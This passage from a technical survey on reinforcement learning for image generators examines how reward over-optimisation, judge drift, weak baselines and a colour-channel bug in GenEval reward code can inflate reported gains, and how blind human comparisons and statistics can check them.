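Another self-generated reward failed differently, by reducing variety. It measured how well the network, given the prompt, could remove noise added to its own image. GenEval scores hardly changed (−0.3 and −0.2 points), but the variety measure fell to 0.60 and 0.56, compared with 0.91 and 0.85 under the prompt-matching reward.

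#### How quickly a frozen judge becomes unreliable

In the same experiment, the frozen judge's scores initially had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the outside evaluators' scores. As the generator moved away from its starting point, the correlation on its new images fell to 0.18, even though the judge's accuracy on the fixed images had not changed. Any fixed evaluator can therefore keep passing a test made before training while becoming nearly useless on the images it has to score during training. The test set needs fresh pairs from the current generator throughout the run.

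Retraining the judge on its own labels didn't solve the problem, because the new labels repeated its mistakes. Chen and Pan retrained it between five rounds of 2,000 training steps. Agreement with the outside evaluators recovered briefly after each update, but the peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last.

#### The repair

The fix keeps the generator's own scores but checks some of them against outside evaluators. For the first 250 steps, the judge changes with the generator. The method then saves a copy of the judge and uses only that copy for rewards, so further training can't change it. The copy scores each image at several noise levels instead of once, which makes it harder for one accidental feature of the finished image to produce a high reward.

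The changing judge still runs beside the saved copy, but only to show where checks are needed. When the two disagree more than usual, the method selects the three images in a group of 12 that the changing judge overrates most relative to the saved copy. HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward score these images, and their combined score replaces the generator's own score. To put the scores on a common scale, the method finds each score's percentile among the starting model's images and converts it to the matching value on a standard normal curve, so the 90th percentile becomes 1.28. It also uses the differences found in the checked images to correct the scores of the unchecked ones.

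If a quarter of the training steps trigger a check, the outside evaluators score $\tfrac14\times\tfrac{3}{12}=\tfrac1{16}$ of all images. Chen and Pan report that this gave significantly higher GenEval and DPG-Bench results than using outside scores for every image, both for Scale-RAE and for a second generator, Show-o2. With half as many checks, the results were still higher on both benchmarks for both generators.

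Fewer outside checks gave better results, possibly because the generator's own scores add information about the prompt that the preference models lack, or because a generator trained only on outside scores has more opportunity to exploit them. After the repair, those three evaluators supply part of the reward, so a rise in their scores is no longer independent evidence of improvement. The two benchmarks still provide independent evidence of prompt following, but they would probably not detect a shift towards the vivid colours that preference models tend to overrate.

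## Checking the gains with human judges and against the untrained model

By the end of a project, a developer may have used every available evaluator to train the generator, choose a checkpoint or correct the reward. The evaluators' scores are then no longer independent evidence of improvement. Human judges can provide that evidence if they don't know which model made each image and the untrained model's images are among the choices.

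### Setting up a blind comparison

Suppose the firm that trains a generator to put names on boats wants to compare it with the model it started from. It chooses 100 prompts that it didn't use for training or checkpoint selection, including some ordinary requests unrelated to boats. Both models generate four images per prompt, using the same four seeds and the sampler settings that users will get. The firm fixes the seeds in advance and shows every image, so nobody can leave out the bad ones.

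Judges see the two sets of four side by side, in random order and without labels. Four nearly identical boats are easy to notice in a set, whereas nobody could detect the repetition from one image per model. For each pair of sets, the judges answer these questions, with ties allowed:

- Which set follows the prompt better?
- Which set is better drawn, whatever the prompt asked for?
- Which set offers more variety among pictures that would suit the request?

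If judges are asked only which image they prefer overall, an attractive picture could win even if it shows the wrong thing. In Chen and Pan's self-scoring runs, for example, the images stayed coherent while their details stopped matching the prompts. The firm can keep judgements of quality separate from judgements of prompt match by asking about quality before it reveals the prompt.

A checklist lets people judge faithfulness more exactly. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) split each prompt into statements such as "the laptop is green" and asked people to mark each one true or false. An image counted as correct only if every statement was true. Written rules settled awkward cases, specifying for example that a black pan does not make a pizza black.

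The firm also mixes in control items whose right answers it knows:

- the same set on both sides, which should produce a tie;
- a set made for a different prompt, which should lose on faithfulness;
- one image repeated four times, which should lose on variety;
- an earlier pair with the sides swapped, which should get the same answers as before.

The firm decides beforehand how many wrong answers disqualify a judge. Two people should also judge some of the same items, so that the firm can measure how far they agree beyond chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, $\kappa=(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two of Bhatnagar's labellers agreed on 98 of 100 images. If each passed about 73% of images, they would agree on 61% by chance, so $\kappa=(0.98-0.61)/(1-0.61)$, or about 0.95.

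Hiding which model made each image doesn't help if judges can recognise the trained model by its saturated colours or enormous letters. Bhatnagar tested for this by asking one labeller to guess the model behind each of 48 images. The labeller got 20 right, no better than chance.

### What 100 pairs can resolve

Suppose the firm's comparison gives these invented results, with one judge per pair:

| Question | Trained wins | Untrained wins | Ties | Trained model's lead | 95% interval |
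|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 52 | 28 | 20 | +24 points | +7 to +41 |
| Quality | 36 | 40 | 24 | −4 points | −21 to +13 |
| Variety | 12 | 58 | 30 | −46 points | −60 to −32 |

With $W$ wins and $L$ losses in $n$ pairs, the lead and its standard error are

$$\hat d=\frac{W-L}{n},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(\frac{W+L}{n}-\hat d^2\Big)}$$

For faithfulness, $\hat d=0.24$ and $s=\sqrt{(0.80-0.058)/100}$, or about 0.086.

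Training has made the generator more faithful and less varied. Its effect on quality is unresolved because the interval includes both a loss of 20 points and a gain of 10, so the firm would be misreporting it as "no loss of quality". Halving the width of the interval would take 400 pairs.

Adding judges to the same 100 prompts helps less than adding prompts. If $m$ people judge each of $n$ prompts and their answers on the same prompt correlate at $c$, the answers are worth about

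$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)c}$$

independent ones. Five people on 100 prompts give 500 answers, but at a correlation of 0.4 these are worth only about 192. The correlation arises because some prompts happen to suit one model, and extra judges can't change that.

### Two panels without the untrained model

Wang and colleagues asked people to compare GRPO-Guard with the ordinary training method on image quality, match with the text and overall quality, using 100 pairs for each of two tasks, GenEval and text rendering. They report a clear advantage for GRPO-Guard in image quality and overall quality, but make no such claim about the match with the text. This advantage agrees with GRPO-Guard's higher held-out scores.

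A test of this size can detect a large difference but not a small one. Without ties, a method needs at least 61 wins in 100 comparisons to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. GRPO-Guard could reach that threshold and still make worse images than the untrained model, because both images in each comparison came from models trained with reinforcement learning.

The human evaluation by Xu and colleagues, who derived Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT from the same objective, has the same gap. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with three methods. Eight people judged images from a pool of 30 prompts on visual quality, match with the prompt and aesthetic preference, without knowing which method had made which image. The judges chose Xu and colleagues' own method 51.4% of the time, GRPO-Guard 29.4% and DiffusionNFT 19.2%.

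The paper doesn't give the total number of answers. The percentages fit a total of 720, or eight people answering three questions on each of 30 prompts, although other totals fit too. If 720 answers were independent, the 22-point lead over GRPO-Guard would have a margin of error of about 6 points. But one person's three answers about the same images are closely related, and so are eight people's answers about the same prompt. If the answers carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, one per prompt, the margin would be about 31 points, which is larger than the lead. The actual margin is probably between these two figures.

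Xu and colleagues conclude that their reward gains "do not merely reflect numerical over-optimization". The panel's judgements show only that their method's images were probably better than those of two rival methods they had trained themselves. All three methods could still have damaged the generator, by different amounts. In the *GDRO* study, judges could also choose the untrained model, which received more votes for quality than either Flow-GRPO checkpoint.

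In each of these studies, the developers of one of the competing methods ran the comparison. Blinding stops judges from favouring that method, but the developers can still favour it when they choose the prompts, checkpoints and settings for the rivals. Developers can limit this bias by fixing those choices before anyone sees the results.

### Qwen-Image-2.0-RL

Most of the experiments so far trained a small set of added weights on one or two rewards. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project that used GRPO with several rewards to train all the weights of a model that generates and edits images. Xu, Gao and colleagues then compared the trained model with the starting model.

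Their rewards for generation cover how well the image matches the prompt, its aesthetics, and the realism and attractiveness of people. For editing, one reward checks whether the editor carried out the instruction and another checks whether a person's face is still recognisably the same. They added the face reward because the VLM-based consistency check missed small changes in identity.

All the rewards except the face check come from fine-tuned VLMs that give marks from 1 to 5. The score is the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the VLM assigns to each. If the VLM assigns probabilities of 0.1 to a 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the score is 4.2. The prompt-matching reward also caps the score of any image that fails the most important requirements, such as the presence and number of objects, so an image cannot make up for a missing object by being beautiful.

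The VLMs were trained on scores that people gave to single images. Xu and colleagues also tried an evaluator trained on choices between two images, but their sample images look better with the single-image version. They attribute this to the extra information in an absolute score. But GRPO subtracts each group's average reward, which removes the absolute level. The difference may have come from the annotators' instructions. Annotators were told to prioritise how well images matched the prompt when comparing pairs, but to rate quality and realism when scoring single images.

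They took several precautions against exploitation and imbalance between the rewards. One concerns classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making images follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network predicts one velocity with the prompt, $v_c$, and one without it, $v_\varnothing$, and the sampler uses

$$v=v_\varnothing+g\,(v_c-v_\varnothing)$$

A guidance scale $g$ of 1 means no guidance, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect.

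| Precaution | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Train on only some of the 40 denoising steps, mainly noisy early ones | Training on all 40 led to reward hacking within a few iterations |
| Use guidance to make the training images but not in the update | With guidance in both, the images collapsed; with none, the generator lost styles and knowledge |
| Normalise each reward within its group before adding them | The reward with the widest scale would dominate |
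| Weight the rewards differently for portraits, typography and other categories | One style would spread to every kind of picture |
| Drop prompts whose images all get similar rewards | Such prompts give little useful signal |
| Train generation and editing separately, then combine them | The two sets of rewards pull the model in different directions |

The run without guidance is a clear case of over-optimisation. The generator could no longer reproduce particular styles or the faces of well-known people, but its reward rose steadily, so a developer watching only the reward would have continued training.

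The prompt filter also removes groups of images with trivial differences in reward, which normalisation would magnify. But the filter uses images from the starting model, so a developer would need to repeat the filtering as the spread of rewards shrinks during training.

To combine the two specialised models, Xu and colleagues train a third model, the student, which starts from the original weights. The student generates an image, and training pulls its velocity at each step towards that of the generation model or the editing model, depending on the task. This stage uses no evaluator. The specialised models use guidance when producing the target velocities, but the student does not, so it learns to reproduce the effect of guidance in a single prediction.

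| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Bench: quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | +2.10 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | +1.57 |
| Match with the prompt | 57.64 | 59.28 | +1.64 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | +4.29 |
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | +6.72 |
| Overall | 55.23 | 57.84 | +2.61 |
| Text-to-image arena rating | 1115 | 1193 | +78 |
| Image-editing arena rating | 1256 | 1349 | +93 |

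Qwen-Image-Bench, the project's own benchmark, uses a judge model trained on more than 130,000 images labelled by 80 professional artists. Scores rose least for aesthetics and match with the prompt, which each had a dedicated reward, and most for creative generation, which had none. If the model had narrowly exploited the rewards, the opposite pattern would have been more likely. The gains come from the whole procedure, including the final combination, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues rely mainly on sample images to argue that each precaution helps.

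### What an arena rating measures

In an arena, users see two anonymous images made from the same request and vote for one. An Elo rating, a system best known from chess, summarises many such votes. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A's image is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale, with 174 rating points equal to one unit of score. In the classic procedure, each vote changes A's rating by $K(S-P)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the step size. With $K=32$, a model predicted to win 63% of the time gains 12 points when it wins and loses 20 when it loses. Its rating settles where the predicted and actual win rates agree. An operator can instead fit all the ratings at once to the full record of votes.

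Given the 93-point rise in the editing arena, voters would be expected to prefer the trained model's edit to the starting model's in about 63% of direct comparisons. For generation, the 78-point rise corresponds to about 61%. These are predictions, because the two models may have earned their ratings mostly against other opponents.

A rating based on $n$ votes against evenly matched opponents with known ratings has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt n$ points. With 1,000 votes for each model, the difference between two ratings has a margin of error of about 30 points, so a rise of 93 would be clear. With 100 votes each, the margin would be about 96 points, so the same rise would fall within it.

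Arena votes have the advantage of coming from people other than the developers. However, a voter who sees one image from each model can't notice that a model draws the same face every time. The vote also combines faithfulness with appeal, so an editor could win with a more attractive picture that changed something it should have left alone. Even experts working alone missed some unrequested changes when they labelled EditReward-Bench, and a casual voter is likely to miss more. If voters also favour vivid colour at a glance, arena scores will rise with the same exaggeration that preference models reward. The firm's three questions and sets of four images avoid most of these problems but yield far fewer votes.

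### How many untrained images match one trained image

A user of the untrained model can also get better results by making several images and keeping the best, a method called best-of-N. To measure the value of training, Bhatnagar tested how many images the untrained model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, must make before the best of them is correct as often as a single image from the trained model. The trained model was Liu and colleagues' public Flow-GRPO model, which they had trained on GenEval with a small KL penalty.

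The answer depends on which model picks the best image and which decides whether it is correct. Bhatnagar used different models for the two tasks. InternVL3.5-8B, a VLM, picked the best image by scoring each one on the model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the image showed the prompt. There were two judges of correctness. One was another VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered questions about the objects, counts and positions. The other applied GenEval's rules to the output of OWLv2, an object detector not used in training. An image counted as correct only if both judges passed it.

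The 398 test prompts follow GenEval's wording. 258 ask for harder combinations of objects that the training reward can recognise, and 140 use everyday objects that it can't recognise. Bhatnagar fixed the prompts, the picker, the limit of 16 images and the main test before making any test images, although the plan is in a private repository rather than a public registry.

| Images | Correct according to both judges |
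|---|---|
| One untrained | 41.2% |
| Best of 16 untrained, chosen by the VLM | 58.8% |
| One trained | 68.0% |
| Best of 16 untrained, chosen perfectly | 75.6% |
| Best of 16 trained, chosen by the VLM | 77.8% |

With a perfect picker, which always finds an image that both judges accept if there is one, 7.5 images from the untrained model match one from the trained model (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). With the VLM as the picker, 32 images from the untrained model were not enough. The untrained model often made a correct image that the VLM failed to choose.

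#### How the judge changes the result

The two automatic judges disagreed about the size of the gap, so Bhatnagar also had people judge one best-of-16 image and one image from the trained model for every prompt. Two researchers who had no part in designing the study provided most of the labels. A second check used new images and followed a plan fixed beforehand.

| Judge | Best of 16 untrained | One trained | Difference, in points | 95% interval |
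|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, first check | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 | −10.3 to −0.8 |
| Detector, same images | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 | −15.6 to −6.0 |
| VLM, same images | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 | −3.3 to +4.3 |
| People, second check | 71.1% | 77.6% | −6.5 | −11.1 to −2.0 |

In the first check, people judged only one of the two images correct on 96 prompts, and on 59 of those it was the trained model's image. An earlier comparison had found a difference of −1.3 points, with an interval from −8.8 to +6.3, but its 80 prompts were too few to detect the gap that appeared with 398.

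The detector roughly doubled the gap because it recognised correct images from the trained model more reliably. Of the images that people judged correct, it passed 89.7% of the trained model's but only 78.9% of the untrained model's. The VLM instead erred in favour of best-of-16, passing 34.7% of its wrong images compared with 18.8% of the trained model's. The picker had chosen each best-of-16 image over 15 others, so the wrong ones tended to have errors that a VLM misses.

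On the prompts with familiar objects, the original GenEval code and the training reward had the same bias as the detector. They passed 81–86% of the trained model's correct images but 56–70% of the untrained model's, and the gaps they measured between the models were 10 to 17 points, compared with 6 to 7 for human judges. This suggests that the trained model had learned both to follow the prompts better and to draw objects in ways that GenEval recognises easily. It didn't do the latter by enlarging the objects, which took up 17% of the image on average, compared with 30% for the untrained model's. So even when a KL penalty preserves image quality, the proxy score can still overstate the gain.

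#### Where the trained model is ahead

The overall gap combines two very different results. About a fifth of the prompts specify where an object should be, such as to the left of another. The table shows the chosen untrained image's lead over one trained image, as judged by people.

| Who chose the untrained image | All prompts | No position | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM with 8 billion parameters, from 16 | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
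| VLM with 38 billion parameters, from 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| The automatic judges, from 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| A person, from up to 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

On prompts that didn't specify a position, the best of a few images from the untrained model was as good as a single image from the trained model, whoever chose it. On position prompts, a person found a correct image among eight from the untrained model for 51.9% of the prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92.4%. The last row is weaker evidence than the others because the same person looked at all of a prompt's untrained-model images in sequence and may have judged them more generously.

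Training also helped with some prompts that the untrained model almost never got right. In up to 128 attempts per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the untrained model missed, and the untrained model solved 3 that the trained model missed. With 1,024 attempts, the untrained model solved 10 of the 20. Most of the other 10 combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

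Prompts that asked for two counted kinds of object, such as three books and four bottles, gave the opposite result. A single image from the trained model was correct for 16.1% of these prompts, while the best of 16 images from the untrained model was correct for 35.4%. Human judges confirmed the difference. The training prompts had asked for only one counted kind of object at a time, which may explain the weakness.

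Most of the trained model's gain came from the early steps of generation. On 33 prompts where training had helped a lot, Bhatnagar used the trained model for the first 8 of the 40 steps and the untrained model for the rest, which kept 89% of the gain. Changes to the first steps mostly affect layout, which fits the large improvement on position.

The correctness scores don't measure image quality, but PickScore and an aesthetic score rated the best-of-16 and trained images about equally. Variety fell after training, even among correct images. By Bhatnagar's measure, 32 images for the same prompt contained the equivalent of 4.3 clearly different pictures before training and 3.1 after. The automatic judges rated a separate Flow-GRPO run without a KL penalty as less accurate on these prompts and no better than best-of-16.

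Choosing from 16 images takes 16.4 times as much computation per prompt as making one, so the savings make up for every 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts. A developer who expects fewer requests, or few that involve positions, may do better with the untrained model and a good method of choosing among its images, which also avoids the loss of variety from training.

### Swapped colours in the GenEval reward

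While reproducing the published scores, Bhatnagar found a fault in the code that computes Flow-GRPO's GenEval reward. The code passes each image to the detector with its colour channels in the order red, green, blue, but the detection library requires blue, green, red. An orange pixel of (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) is therefore processed as a blue one of (0.2, 0.4, 0.8). The official GenEval code passes the image file instead, which the library loads with the channels in the right order.

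| Model | Published score | With swapped channels | With the official code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.63 | 0.651 | 0.680 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.933 | 0.935 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.94 | 0.930 | 0.931 |

The swapped-channel fault lowers the untrained model's score by 0.03 but the trained models' scores by at most 0.002, which inflates the measured gain from training. Flow-GRPO's measured gain is 0.282 with swapped channels and 0.255 with the official code. The published scores imply a gain of 0.32, a quarter more than the official code gives.

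The trained models may be less affected because they were trained with a detector that received the wrong colours, and so learned to draw objects that it can recognise by shape alone. Another possible explanation is that their scores are close to the maximum, which leaves less room for a difference. Nobody has tested which explanation is right. The fault accounts for only a small part of the improvement, but it affects any project that reuses this reward code. The safest remedy is to score both models with the official code, even if training used the faulty version.

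### The untrained model's settings

A gain is the difference between two scores, so anything that lowers the untrained model's score makes training look more effective. The most important setting is often guidance. Bhatnagar measured its effect on the untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 87 development prompts:

| Measure | Scale 1 (no guidance) | Scale 2.5 | Scale 4.5 | Scale 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
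| One image correct | 22.1% | 39.6% | 43.6% | 45.3% |
| Best of 16 correct, chosen by the VLM | 41.6% | 54.8% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| At least one of 32 correct | 59.8% | 78.2% | 77.0% | 75.9% |

Raising guidance from 1 (no guidance) to 4.5 nearly doubles the untrained model's accuracy on a single image. If a trained model scored 65% on these prompts, its gain would be 43 points over the untrained model at guidance 1 but only 21 points over the same model at 4.5, so about half of the larger gain would come from the choice of guidance setting.

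Papers differ in their guidance settings. Bhatnagar notes that Flow-GRPO's developers sample the untrained model at a guidance of 4.5, with 40 steps and 512-pixel images, so the ImageReward of 0.87 they report for it on DrawBench presumably reflects guided images. Xu and colleagues turned guidance off in both training and evaluation to give all the methods the same conditions. This is reasonable for comparing trained models with each other, but the untrained model is at its weakest without guidance, so its score under these conditions is not comparable with Flow-GRPO's 0.87.

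ImageReward scores also depend on the prompts. In the experiments described earlier, the untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored from 0.74 to 1.06 on different sets of prompts. A developer who takes the untrained model's score from one paper and the trained model's from another could find a gain or loss that training did not cause.

DiffusionNFT needs two comparisons because its trained model works without guidance. An unguided image takes half the computation of a guided one, so comparing the trained and untrained models without guidance shows what training adds for the same computation. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one at its best guidance scale shows what training adds beyond what users can already get by adjusting guidance. A claim about better images should rest on the second comparison. The developer should choose the guidance scale on separate prompts, as Bhatnagar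 did, and report it with the number of steps, the resolution and the prompts.

A rival training method can also be a weak baseline if its run is too short. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method passed Flow-GRPO's final reward after 25 of 50 training steps. The Flow-GRPO runs in the GRPO-Guard experiments lasted from 480 to 1,860 steps. Projects can use different numbers of images per step, but Flow-GRPO was probably still improving after 50 steps. The result is evidence that the new method learns faster, but it does not show which method would produce better images once both had trained for long enough.
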